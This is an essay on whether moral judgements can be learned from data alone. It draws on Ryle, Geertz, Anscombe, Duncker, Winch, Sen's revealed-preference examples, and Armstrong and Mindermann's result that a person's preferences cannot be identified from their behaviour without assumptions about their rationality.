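# Whether moral judgement can be read off data without historical, cultural or contextual understanding

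## The question and the terms it needs

Data-driven ethics is the view that records of what people do, approve of and write are enough to derive moral judgements, without moral principles supplied in advance. The term also covers methods that apply this view. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, person or practice is right or wrong, good or bad. The phrase can also mean the ability to reach such verdicts well. Critics hold that people can't derive a verdict from a record without understanding the circumstances, culture and history behind it and having some view of what morality is.

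The idea that moral judgement can be read off data predates computers. In *Morality*, an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science of morality, Barrett (2026) describes the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that morality is the carrying out of a society's rules. If Durkheim was right, an observer could write down a people's morality by watching them and asking questions. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, quote the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who said that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are "the data of ethics", as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Because Ross included only these people's convictions, somebody has to decide who counts as thoughtful.

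Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, dropped even that filter. They used 18,254,285 comparisons between pairs of outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and somebody must die. Their method fits a model to each person's choices and merges the models into one. When a car meets a new dilemma, it uses the merged model to predict how the whole population would vote and takes the winning option. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that a machine can make ethical decisions this way even though philosophers have argued over principles for centuries without agreeing. They reserve the method for cases where every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle the choice.

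### Three things the claim may mean

The claim that right and wrong can be learned from data could mean that data can be used to predict the moral judgements people will make, to identify the values they hold, or to establish what is right. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test. A researcher holds back some of the verdicts, has the system predict them, and counts how many it gets right. That score doesn't depend on whether the verdicts were morally sound. In 1838 delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, a case that Kim and colleagues cite against treating votes as a moral tool. A clerk who knew the delegates well might have predicted the result exactly, but his success would not have shown whether they were right.

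Recovering people's values means finding the reasons for their verdicts. Two people may both say that the car should spare the child, one because the child has more years to live and the other because adults owe children protection. A system can predict both verdicts perfectly without distinguishing these reasons, until a case involves a terminally ill child and the reasons lead to different verdicts. The word *values* is also ambiguous. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that it can mean either what people see as desirable or ethical principles. Only the first can be studied by observation alone. Even then, there is more than one candidate for what to recover. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes expressed intentions, revealed preferences and objective interests. A smoker who asks for help with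 quitting and then buys another packet has an expressed intention that conflicts with his revealed preference, and his interest in good health is a reason to favour the intention.

Establishing what is right requires distinguishing descriptive claims from normative ones. A descriptive claim is about what is the case, including what people do, value or approve. A normative claim is about what ought to be done, or what is right, wrong, good or bad. "Lying to a customer is wrong" is a normative claim, while "Most people here think that lying to a customer is wrong" is descriptive, even though the opinion it describes is a moral one. The word *morality* has both uses, as Barrett explains, and cognitive scientists have mostly studied morality in the descriptive sense.

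The size of the gap between the two sorts of claim is a question for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and how anyone could know them. Barrett sets out the main division. Some moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what people think, so a whole community can be mistaken. Durkheim's followers hold that whatever people agree on is moral. On their view an excellent opinion survey would come close to settling a moral question, whereas for the realist it would be evidence at best. A survey cannot easily show which view is correct, because if nine people in ten said that agreement makes an act right, the realist would count that as one more opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* says that empirical investigation does not seem able to settle a moral question without a prior moral assumption. So success at prediction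 does not by itself establish what is right, though it might do so with a further premise that somebody can defend.

The website's creators wanted to understand how people decide. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about going further, since their voting system began with the realisation that the same answers could also be used to automate decisions. They are less clear about what they promise for those decisions. They call them "credible" but, as Kim and colleagues notice, never equate a credible decision with an ethical one. They do cite an argument from Conitzer and others that pooling many people's moral views may give a better result than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This would narrow the gap between credible and ethical decisions, and it is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but pooling will not remove a prejudice that most of the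 voters share.

Other researchers move from describing moral views to making moral judgements without saying so. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their moral terms. They also list eleven papers whose authors place their work in descriptive or applied ethics but build models that judge new situations. These include the papers on Delphi, a program that answers users' moral questions.

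### What the records already contain

How much a system has learned from data depends on how much judgement the data already contained. For example, a silent video might show a man handing an official an envelope of cash. He may be paying a fine, offering a bribe, giving a present or repaying a loan.

Film of this sort records observed behaviour as positions and movements, and it contains the least interpretation of any record that data-driven ethics draws on. But someone chose where to point the camera, and that choice can matter more than it seems to. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to move among pedestrians by observing them, and it picked up the habit of keeping to the right. Kim and colleagues remark that it might have learned to jostle if it had observed a crowded New York pavement. The good result was partly due to the choice of well-behaved pedestrians.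 Still, the film of the envelope contains no statement that anyone did anything wrong, or even that anyone paid for something.

When a survey asks whether a man acted wrongly, each answer is already a judgement, made after the respondent has decided what was going on and what counted against the act. The people who write the questions make judgements too. The Moral Machine varied the number, sex, age and health of the possible victims, but left out race. Kim and colleagues call that omission an ethical choice, since a survey that included race might have recorded a bias that nobody wanted to build into a car.

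There is experimental evidence that giving a verdict differs from reporting what one sees. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants saw only the pictures or texts and said which features were present. The researchers then applied the code, counting a violation wherever a participant had ticked any feature. Another group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it. The study used 2,000 items per code, and 20 people judged each item by each method. Because the codes depended only on the features, the two methods should have given the same results. Instead, the share of people whose answers amounted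 to "violation" differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. The group that judged violations directly usually found fewer.

Lack of context might have explained the gap, so the researchers told another group what the features were for, such as clothes that had to suit an office or a school. The gap remained. The participants were online workers applying made-up rules, and none of the cases involved serious wrongdoing, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to murder or fraud. Still, the experiment makes it hard to maintain that people who label something a "violation" are merely reporting its features. If deciding what violates a dress code involves more than that, deciding what is "wrong" is unlikely to be any simpler.

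Written text usually interprets events without giving the grounds for the interpretation. A newspaper that prints "businessman bribes planning officer" has already decided what the businessman gave and why, and the word *bribe* condemns the act as well as describing it. The reader may never learn what the reporter knew. Vida and colleagues make a related complaint that much of the work they surveyed looks for particular words and disregards the wider situation. They also show that this work draws on a narrow range of text. Of the 92 papers, 32 used Twitter and nine used Reddit, and three quarters of the 33 that named a language dealt with English.

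Ethnographic and historical records contain the most interpretation. An anthropologist who had lived in the official's town for two years might write that families bring him money at the new year, that he returns gifts of about the same worth at their weddings, and that nobody expects a favour. Her note clarifies what the film leaves open, because she has found out what the act means to the people who perform it. She may have got it wrong, or seen what the town wanted her to see. Her categories may also come from elsewhere. Barrett observes that the theories that have most influenced cognitive science come largely from European traditions, while ethnographic work suggests that everyday moral judgement often depends on relationships and care, which researchers have examined less. A court archive has different gaps, since it records whom the judges convicted of bribery but omits people nobody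 chose to prosecute.

A program that learns from a million labelled verdicts relies on people who used their own understanding of context and culture to interpret each case. Even if the program is accurate, its accuracy would not show that moral judgement can do without such understanding.

### Working from cases and from principles

Writers on machine ethics classify methods by where their moral content comes from. The usual division appears in Sołoducha's *Wyzwania związane z tworzeniem etyki typu data driven dla maszyn* (2023), a Polish paper on data-driven ethics for autonomous machines. A top-down method begins with a general principle, such as a duty never to deceive or an instruction to bring about the best consequences, and derives from it the standards for judging particular acts. A bottom-up method collects information about which patterns of behaviour a society accepts, or which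 have proved advantageous in evolution, and generalises them into norms. Hybrid methods use both.

Data-driven ethics is bottom-up by definition, but "bottom-up" can mislead because it may describe either how a learner picks up a norm or what justifies the norm. Parents who praise a child for sharing are teaching from cases, but they had already decided that sharing is good. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier writing on machine ethics dealt with how norms are taught and left out what justifies them. A machine might therefore learn entirely from examples while its morality still comes from the principles of whoever picked the examples.

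The voting system for cars looks like as pure a bottom-up method as anyone has built, but it also relies on a moral principle. Different ways of counting the same ballots can produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, given their model of preferences, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because a wide family of rules will all accept the option with the highest typical utility, the model's measure of how strongly people favour an option. The proof covers rules that ignore who cast each vote, treat the options alike, and never penalise an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Most people would accept those conditions for a fair election, but no visitor to the website voted for them. The requirement that every voter count equally is a significant moral principle imposed from above.

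### Three steps from the film to a verdict

Suppose somebody wants to reach a verdict on the man with the envelope and has only the film to start from. They have to infer what he did from the recorded movement, then what values lay behind the act, and then what is right from the values held.

To tell what a man is doing when he hands an official an envelope, an observer has to know things that a film of it does not show: whether the office takes fines in cash, whether a decision was pending, whether the official lent the man money last spring. Paying a fine and paying a bribe may look identical on film. A program trained on films of convicted bribers may treat the envelope as the sign of a bribe and label every motorist who pays a parking fine at the counter a briber. A visitor from a country where nobody pays fines in cash could easily make the same mistake. The survey question "Is it wrong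 to bribe an official?" already names the act, so good answers to it don't show that a person or a machine could recognise a bribe.

Suppose it was a bribe. The act alone doesn't show what the man valued. He may care more about his own convenience than about fairness. He may detest bribery but have paid because the official had been delaying his daughter's medical papers for three months. Or he may think that everyone ahead of him in the queue has paid, so that the money only buys back his place. These explanations all fit the act, but they differ in what he believed as well as in what he wanted. An observer who assumes that people always do what they think best will conclude that everyone who pays a bribe approves of bribery.

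Knowing what values people hold does not establish what is right. Suppose a careful survey finds that nine in ten townspeople see no harm in small payments to officials. Concluding that the payment was right requires a linking premise, an added normative claim that connects facts about people to a conclusion about what is right, such as "Whatever most of a community approves is right there." Kim and colleagues find a premise of this kind in the voting scheme for cars, namely that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. In the town, the tenth person may be the one who cannot afford to pay and waits all year for a permit, or the nine may approve because they falsely believe that the official draws no salary. Someone who noticed the false belief might prefer the premise that approval is evidence of rightness only when people know the relevant facts. They would then need a different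 survey, one that told the townspeople what the official earns before asking for their views.

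## From a recorded movement to the act that was done

The difficulty of telling a fine from a bribe on film also arises with much smaller movements. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who quickly close their right eyes. One has a twitch he can't control, while the other is winking at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement each time. If the boys are playing cards and the wink tells a partner what an opponent holds, the winker is cheating and the boy with the twitch is not. Anyone judging the boys must first find out what each of them was doing.

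Ryle contrasted a thin description of such a movement, which mentions only the eyelid, with a thick description, which also mentions the signal, the friend who should notice it and the code that the two share. Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, explains that for Ryle the thick description gives more information about the same act. A boy who winks does one thing, unlike a visitor who greets his aunt and pats her dog. He contracts his eyelid, and this is a wink because he does it deliberately and the friends have a code. Ryle thought many verbs work this way. An officer can't order a soldier simply to obey. He has to name something to do, such as lowering his arms, and the soldier obeys by lowering them. A film would show the arms coming down, but a viewer would have to know about the order to tell that the soldier was obeying.

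The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *Thick Description*, borrowed Ryle's term to describe what anthropologists do in the field and added a story he had heard in Morocco in 1968. In 1912 Berber robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen, killed two of his visitors and took his goods. Custom entitled him to damages of four or five times the value of the goods, but the French, who were then taking control of the country, had banned the trade pacts that such claims depended on. The local French captain told Cohen he could go after the robbers at his own risk. Cohen, the sheikh who held his pact and a party of armed men went into the robbers' territory, captured a shepherd and took the tribe's sheep. The tribesmen rode out to fight, saw who the raiders were and decided to talk. They agreed on 500 sheep, and Cohen picked out the best ones. When he brought them home, the French accused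 him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

Film of the raid would show armed men seizing another tribe's animals. A viewer who labelled it "theft" would condemn a robbery victim for collecting damages. The robbers' tribe understood the raid as a claim for compensation and paid. The French saw the sheep and heard Cohen's explanation, but did not believe it.

Geertz concluded that anthropologists never reach a layer of bare fact. He called their data "our own constructions of other people's constructions", because a field note records how the anthropologist understood an informant's own interpretation of events. Descombes thinks this goes well beyond Ryle. Writing "the king's palace" in a note takes more knowledge of the country than writing "a tall building with armed guards", but it is still a description, and it is false if the king lives elsewhere. If the anthropologist's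 account were purely interpretation, it would be hard to say what could prove it wrong. Geertz did expect a good account to sort winks from twitches and real winks from imitations. An account can do that only if there is a fact about which of these the boy did, so Ryle's version is the safer basis.

### Why nobody can list the exceptions in advance

Two friends can make up a code for winking, but many of the acts that people judge morally, such as selling, promising, marrying and stealing, depend on institutions that a whole society maintains. In *On Brute Facts*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) described a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer. He delivers them and sends a bill, and she owes him money. Anscombe argued that the debt consists in these facts and no others, but only in the context of institutions such as buying and selling. The statement "I owe the grocer" does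 not describe those institutions, just as "I gave him a shilling" does not describe the currency. Without such institutions, nobody could owe a grocer anything, and a piece of paper with a sum on it would not be a bill.

Anscombe used the word *brute* for the plainer facts that make a description true in the right context. The grocer's carting potatoes to the house and leaving them there is brute relative to his having supplied them. His having supplied them is brute relative to the customer's owing him money, and her owing him money is brute relative to her being solvent. No fact is therefore simply "raw data" or "interpretation". A delivery log with the entry "supplied" involves more interpretation than footage from a camera at the front door, but less than the grocer's list of debtors. As Wiseman (2020) notes in *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs*, Anscombe appealed to this relation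 in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, where she advised philosophers to lay moral philosophy aside until they had an adequate philosophy of psychology.

Even where the institutions exist, an order, a delivery and a bill do not always create a debt. The transaction may be a scene in an amateur film, and the customer may even eat the potatoes afterwards because the grocer doesn't care what happens to them. But not every unusual circumstance has this effect. A customer who suddenly loses everything she has and goes to prison still owes the money, though she can't pay it.

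Anscombe held that we can never completely list the exceptions to a rule such as "a customer owes the grocer if he delivered what she ordered", because for each special context one can always imagine a further one that puts it in a new light. The film suggests an exception for cases where the two were acting. But if the film-makers had agreed to buy their props at the shop's usual prices, somebody does owe him for the potatoes. If he had also promised to waive the bill if his shop sign appeared in the film, and it did, nobody owes him anything. The same goes for plainer descriptions, such as saying that he supplied the potatoes. A grocer who leaves potatoes at a house has not supplied them if he has arranged for a stranger to take them away soon afterwards. One could define supplying as leaving the potatoes there in the absence of anything that would stop this from being a case of supplying,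 but that definition explains nothing because it relies on the idea of supplying.

Geertz opposed some anthropologists' project of writing out a culture as systematic rules, an "ethnographic algorithm" in his phrase, so that anyone who followed them could pass for a native. He complained that they mistook knowing how to do something for doing it, as if knowing how to wink were winking. Anscombe's potato example suggests a further problem, that the rules would never be finished.

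None of this made Anscombe a sceptic. A customer can know that the grocer has supplied her with potatoes without searching the shop for film crews, because exceptional circumstances "do not come into consideration without reason". A program that treated every billed delivery as a sale would also be right nearly every time, without a list of exceptions, and that counts in favour of learning from data. It is less reassuring about moral judgement, because people who do wrong often take care to make things look normal. A fraudster makes a false invoice by copying a genuine one, so a program that goes by what usually accompanies an invoice will let it through.

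### Opposite verdicts on the "same" practice

Mistakes about what an act is can also affect comparisons between whole societies. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker made this argument in 1939, and Ragsdale sets out his reasoning in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. If two groups give opposite verdicts on what looks like the same practice, an observer has to check that it has the same situational meaning for both before concluding that their moral principles differ. Duncker used "situational meaning" for what the people who perform and judge an act take it to be, given their beliefs and circumstances.

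Duncker's example was lending at interest. In biblical times it was the sin of usury, and today people accept it as routine. Duncker pointed out that borrowers used to need loans mainly in order to live, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from their distress. Under capitalism, borrowers use loans as capital to make a profit, and it is fitting for the lender to have a share. He concluded that lending had acquired a second meaning with its own valuation, not that people had come to value the same act differently. If he was right, a table that set "lending at interest: wrong" beside "lending at interest: permissible" would show a moral disagreement that did not exist. Both meanings can also exist at the same time. A lender who charges a desperate family a ruinous rate today may be doing what the old rule condemned, while a bank that finances a new bakery is not.

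Philosophers who discuss relativism often treat the killing of aged parents in a similar way. Suppose a people believes that the dead keep for ever the bodies they had when they died. A son who kills his father before the old man grows frail may be trying to spare him an eternity of infirmity, and neighbours who praise the son may care as much about parents as foreigners who call him a murderer do. If the belief is false, though, the father has lost his last years for nothing. The son's reason explains why the neighbours praise him, but it does not show that they are right.

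Ragsdale applies the analysis to abortion, where opponents generally believe that the foetus is fully human and defenders of choice generally deny it. The two sides could agree on every biological detail and still disagree about whether the foetus is fully human, because that description involves a view about whose life has full moral standing. This is a difficulty for Duncker, since an apparent difference in how people understand the situation can be partly a moral disagreement.

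The hypothesis also risks becoming impossible to refute. Duncker proposed an "invariant relation between meaning and value", so that wherever valuations differ, meanings differ too. A researcher who infers the difference in meaning from the difference in verdicts will never find a counterexample. Testing the hypothesis requires separate evidence of what each group takes the act to be, which much research doesn't collect. Psychologists often study values by having people rank words such as *equality* in order of importance, and Ragsdale complains that they assume, without testing it, that the words mean the same to everyone. When he asked people to interpret the words they had ranked, he found that the meaning tended to vary with the rank. Someone who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from someone who ranked it last. Collecting more rankings would not have revealed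 this, because rankings don't record what people mean by the words.

### Whose concepts identify the act

For Duncker, a fair comparison between two verdicts requires knowing how the participants understand the act. The British philosopher Peter Winch made a stronger claim in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), that the participants' own concepts make a social act the act it is. Winch argued that, although thunder existed before anybody had a concept of it, people could not have given and obeyed orders before they had some idea of an order, because obeying involves recognising that someone has given one. A woman who marks a cross on a slip of paper is voting only if her society holds elections and she has some idea of how her mark is connected with the government that follows. On this view, an observer who sorts behaviour only by how it looks has not yet described any social act.

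Winch allowed social scientists to use terms that participants do not know, as long as the terms depend on concepts that participants have. A shopkeeper may never have heard the economists' term "liquidity preference", roughly a wish to hold cash. But economists could not use it without understanding what it is to run a business, which requires understanding money, profit, cost and risk as the shopkeeper does.

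The claim is convincing for orders and votes but harder to apply when the people involved understand events differently. Cohen and the robbers' tribe regarded the sheep as damages, while the French regarded them as evidence of dealings with rebels, and Winch's principle does not by itself decide between them. Moral criticism raises a more serious problem. The officials and builders of a town may sincerely call every payment between them a present. If their concept alone fixed what they were doing, neither an outsider nor the first local reformer to see the payments differently could find bribery there. A more defensible version of Winch's claim is that an observer has to begin with the participants' concepts. If she never learns that the payments count as presents, she will misunderstand why people make them and why a refusal gives offence, but learning this does not prevent her from asking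 whether the presents buy planning permission.

### Whether context is only more data

A defender of data-driven ethics can accept nearly all of this and still have a good reply. If context consists of facts, people can record it, and a program that lacks context needs only a bigger record. The examples all depend on such facts. A wink differs from a twitch because the boy meant to signal to his friend, and the sale differs from the film scene because of what the customer and the grocer had arranged. Cohen's claim depended on a pact, and the meaning of lending changed because borrowers began to use loans differently. Anscombe gives the reply some support, since on her account a debt consists of nothing beyond ordinary facts in their setting.

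The reply is right about many mistakes, because the missing context is information that more records would supply. A viewer who mistakes a parody of a wink for a real one because the film starts too late needs a film that starts earlier. Conventions can't be photographed, but they affect what people do, and that can be recorded. If a boy's friend leaves the room every time the boy winks and never when he twitches, a patient observer can work out that they have a code.

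Critics of data-driven ethics usually mean something else, namely that one must already know what matters in order to select the records and read them. Cohen told the French what the sheep were, and they still got it wrong. The argument for this view has five premises:

1. No record contains everything about an event, so someone has to choose what to record and, later, which records to consult about a particular act.
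2. Facts do not come marked as relevant or irrelevant. A running camera matters if the grocer is acting a part, but not if a documentary crew is filming an ordinary day in his shop.
3. Nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that would change what the act was.
4. Choosing well in a new case therefore takes a grasp of the practice, such as an understanding of what a sale is and what would undo one.
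5. Records cannot supply that grasp, because reading them correctly already requires it.

It would follow that whoever identifies acts from records must bring to them an understanding that did not come from records.

Storing more data does little to weaken the premise that someone has to choose. Even with an archive of everything a town's cameras and telephones had ever picked up, someone would have to decide which few minutes bore on one payment. The examples of the grocer and the film-makers support the premises about relevance and about the unfinished list. The premise that records cannot supply a grasp of the practice is the doubtful one, because people seem to acquire that grasp from examples. A child learns by going to shops, playing shopkeeper with plastic fruit and getting birthday presents, not from a list of the circumstances that cancel a sale. In time she knows that nobody owes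 anything for the plastic fruit. Anscombe herself wrote that one can indicate the facts that may amount to a debt only roughly, by giving a few diverse examples, and that one can explain "normal circumstances" only by giving examples of exceptions. If people have nothing better than examples to teach with, a program might also learn from examples, without a complete list, as the child does.

One answer to this objection is that examples do not settle which resemblance between them counts. A program whose only examples of cameras came from staged sales might learn that cameras cancel debts. Duncker saw a similar weakness in behaviourism, which explained learning by association. Walter's essay for Duncker's centenary, *„Man kann einen Unterschied nicht töten“*, quotes Duncker's 1927 description of the behaviourist rule: whatever has often occurred together sticks together, no matter how the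 contents are related. But a few documentaries among the examples would correct the mistake about cameras, and children make and correct mistakes of the same kind. The possibility of such mistakes therefore does not show that learning from examples must go wrong.

A more telling question is how a learner finds out which examples show which act. Anyone who has labelled each film "sale" or "not a sale" has already identified the act. Without labels, a program might separate sales from scenes acted for a film by noticing that money changes hands after some deliveries and not others, but it would then class Anscombe's customer in prison with the actress. Neither of them pays, although only the prisoner is in debt. To tell them apart, the program would need other evidence, such as the grocer's reminders, his ledger or a court's judgment. The people who wrote these were all applying the concept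 of a debt, as we would expect on Winch's view.

The claim that understanding has to come before any records is therefore too strong. A learner that started without understanding could acquire it, or something that serves the same purpose, from records made by people who had it. The learner would also acquire their mistakes. If French military reports were all that survived from Marmusha in 1912, Cohen would appear in them as a spy. A thousand more reports from the same fort would only make the charge look better supported. To correct it, someone would have to suspect that the sheep meant something else and ask the Berbers.

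## From observed behaviour to the values behind it

If the Berbers confirm that Cohen took the sheep as damages, a historian knows what he did but not what he cared about. He may have wanted his money back, justice for his two dead visitors, or a reputation as a trader whom nobody could safely rob. He would have gone after the same flock for any of these reasons. Economists and computer scientists have looked for a general method of inferring preferences from actions.

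### What a choice reveals

In 1948 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumers based on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. If a shopper buys pears when she could have had apples for the same money, an economist can infer that she prefers pears without asking her. This works only if her choices are consistent with each other, so economists laid down conditions of internal consistency, which compare choices only with other choices. One condition, contraction consistency, requires that someone who chooses an option from a larger set also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. For example, someone who picks pears from a stall with pears, apples and plums should still pick pears after the plums sell out.

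In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who breaks this condition. The fruit basket reaches her with one apple left, and she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. If *x* is taking nothing, *y* is taking the apple that is left and *z* is taking the other apple, she chooses *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*} but *x* from {*x*, *y*}. She also breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who chooses one option when she could have had another should never choose the second when the first is available. Her apparent preference between an apple and nothing reverses when the second apple is removed.

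The guest's choices make sense to anyone brought up to leave the last apple for somebody else. Throughout the evening, she liked apples and didn't want to deprive the others. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The example is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn moral values from choices, because the guest's consideration for other people is what makes her look irrational.

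A defender of revealed preference can reply that the economist described the options badly. Taking one of two apples is different from taking the last apple, so the guest never reversed a preference between the same two options. The reply is fair, but the economist now has to know which differences matter to her. He can't split an option in two whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, because then no choices would ever count as inconsistent. If he splits options only where the difference matters, he is relying on a knowledge of manners that he didn't get from these two choices. Watching more dinners might help him guess that guests have a rule against taking the last one, if he saw them leave the last potato and the last slice of cake, but he still wouldn't know whether they were being considerate or were afraid of looking greedy.

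An older example from economics has the same form but doesn't involve manners. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may think that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can be trusted with a steak, in which case his opinion of the cook has changed but his tastes haven't. An economist with only a list of their choices would find the same inconsistency in the diner and the guest.

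### Policy, planner and reward function

Computer scientists meet this problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a reward function, which represents the agent's goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The agent then learns to act in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to revealed preference and distinguish between using it to learn what a person values and using it to copy their behaviour. An inaccurate reward function is a problem for the first use, but an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert driver can accept one that misses what the driver cared about, as long as the robot drives well.

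Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what this inference requires when the person is not perfectly rational, as nobody is. They describe the person with three mathematical objects:

- Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation.
- Her reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
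- Her planner, *p*, is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into her policy. It includes all her biases and blunders.

A person's planner *p* turns her reward function *R* into her policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer can learn π by watching her, but he wants to know *R*, and he can't see *p* either. Any pair of a planner and a reward function that produces π is compatible with what he has seen. Armstrong and Mindermann make his task easier than any real one by supposing that he knows the whole policy. He can then predict everything she will ever do, so collecting more observations can't help him find *R*.

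Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R* there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes *p* to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, there is a reward function from which the planner produces that policy. This follows from what "can produce" means. So the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

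If a woman has met a hungry neighbour ten times while carrying food and has shared it every time, at least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for sharing | Reward for keeping | How she chooses | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to share and gets what she wants | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Shares 10 times in 10 |
| She wants to hoard and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Shares 10 times in 10 |
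| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Shares whatever the rewards are | Shares 10 times in 10 |

An observer who starts by giving each explanation a one-in-three chance will still do so after the ten observations, because all three explanations made them certain. A thousand more meetings would not change this. But the difference between the explanations matters to anyone who wants to do her a favour. If a friend arranged ten more chances to share, she would gain 10 points under the first explanation, lose 10 under the second, and be unaffected under the third.

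The table contains simple versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any policy. One combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Another reverses the signs of those rewards and uses a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The last has a reward function of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. Under the greedy pair, the woman wants everything she does. This seems sensible when she shares food, but it also means that if she trips and drops the food in the road, she wanted to drop it.

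Reversing the signs also works on sensible explanations. Suppose a good psychologist has given a realistic account of the woman, with a reward function *R* for what she wants and a planner *p* for her weaknesses. A reversed planner, −*p*, treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If it is given the opposite of her reward function, the two reversals cancel, giving −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. In this second account she hates everything she seems to love, but she behaves in exactly the same way. She also says the same things about herself, because speaking is part of her policy too.

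### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The hoarder who always fails seems so contrived that this preference ought to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann checked this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

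Measured by program length, the psychologist's account has almost no advantage over its reversal. The program for the reversed account is the original program plus a short instruction to flip the signs of both parts. The same instruction turns the reversed account back into the original, so neither program can be much longer than the other.

Programs for the degenerate pairs are about as short as a program for any compatible pair can be. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the woman's policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes very little extra code. For the woman with no preference, it is enough to add a reward function of zero and an instruction to ignore it.

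A sensible account is probably longer, because it also has to specify where the woman's behaviour falls short of what she wants. For example, people will offer more or less for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. To treat this as a bias, an account of their preferences must include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, but they don't prove it and they label it a conjecture. Even if they are wrong, the observer would still have to rule out the reversed account.

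Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole, which is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the single character 0 and every rival takes millions of characters. In that language, the simplest explanation would be the right one. Changing languages alters the length of any program by at most the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few characters. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But the loophole doesn't help the observer much, because whoever designed the special language would already need to know the sensible account.

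### What people assume about one another

Most people would find the theory of the failed hoarder absurd. They infer one another's values every day, often from far fewer than ten observations, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

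They call these "normative assumptions", but the norms are mainly norms of rationality, which someone with no moral views could hold. They also compare the result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, although what a person wants is itself a fact about her.

Researchers can infer a great deal about people's values from their behaviour if they assume, as they often do, that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the better option and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the standard version, the chance of each action is proportional to *e*^(β × value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. With β at about 2.2, a woman who values sharing at 1 and keeping at 0 will share nine times in ten. A hoarder who values sharing at −1 and keeping at 0 will share once in ten, by mistake, and a woman with no preference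 will share half the time.

The woman who likes to share then has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35 per cent, of sharing ten times out of ten. The chance is one in 1,024 for the woman with no preference and one in ten billion for the hoarder. The same ten observations, which settled nothing before, now favour the sharer by about 357 to 1 over the woman with no preference and by about 3.5 billion to 1 over the hoarder.

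The assumption that makes it easy to infer values from behaviour, which would otherwise be impossible, becomes more substantial when someone has to say which departures from rationality are normal. Until then, a defender of data-driven ethics could reasonably call it minor, since nearly everyone accepts it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If observers from two countries interpret the same act differently, the values they infer will partly depend on where they grew up.

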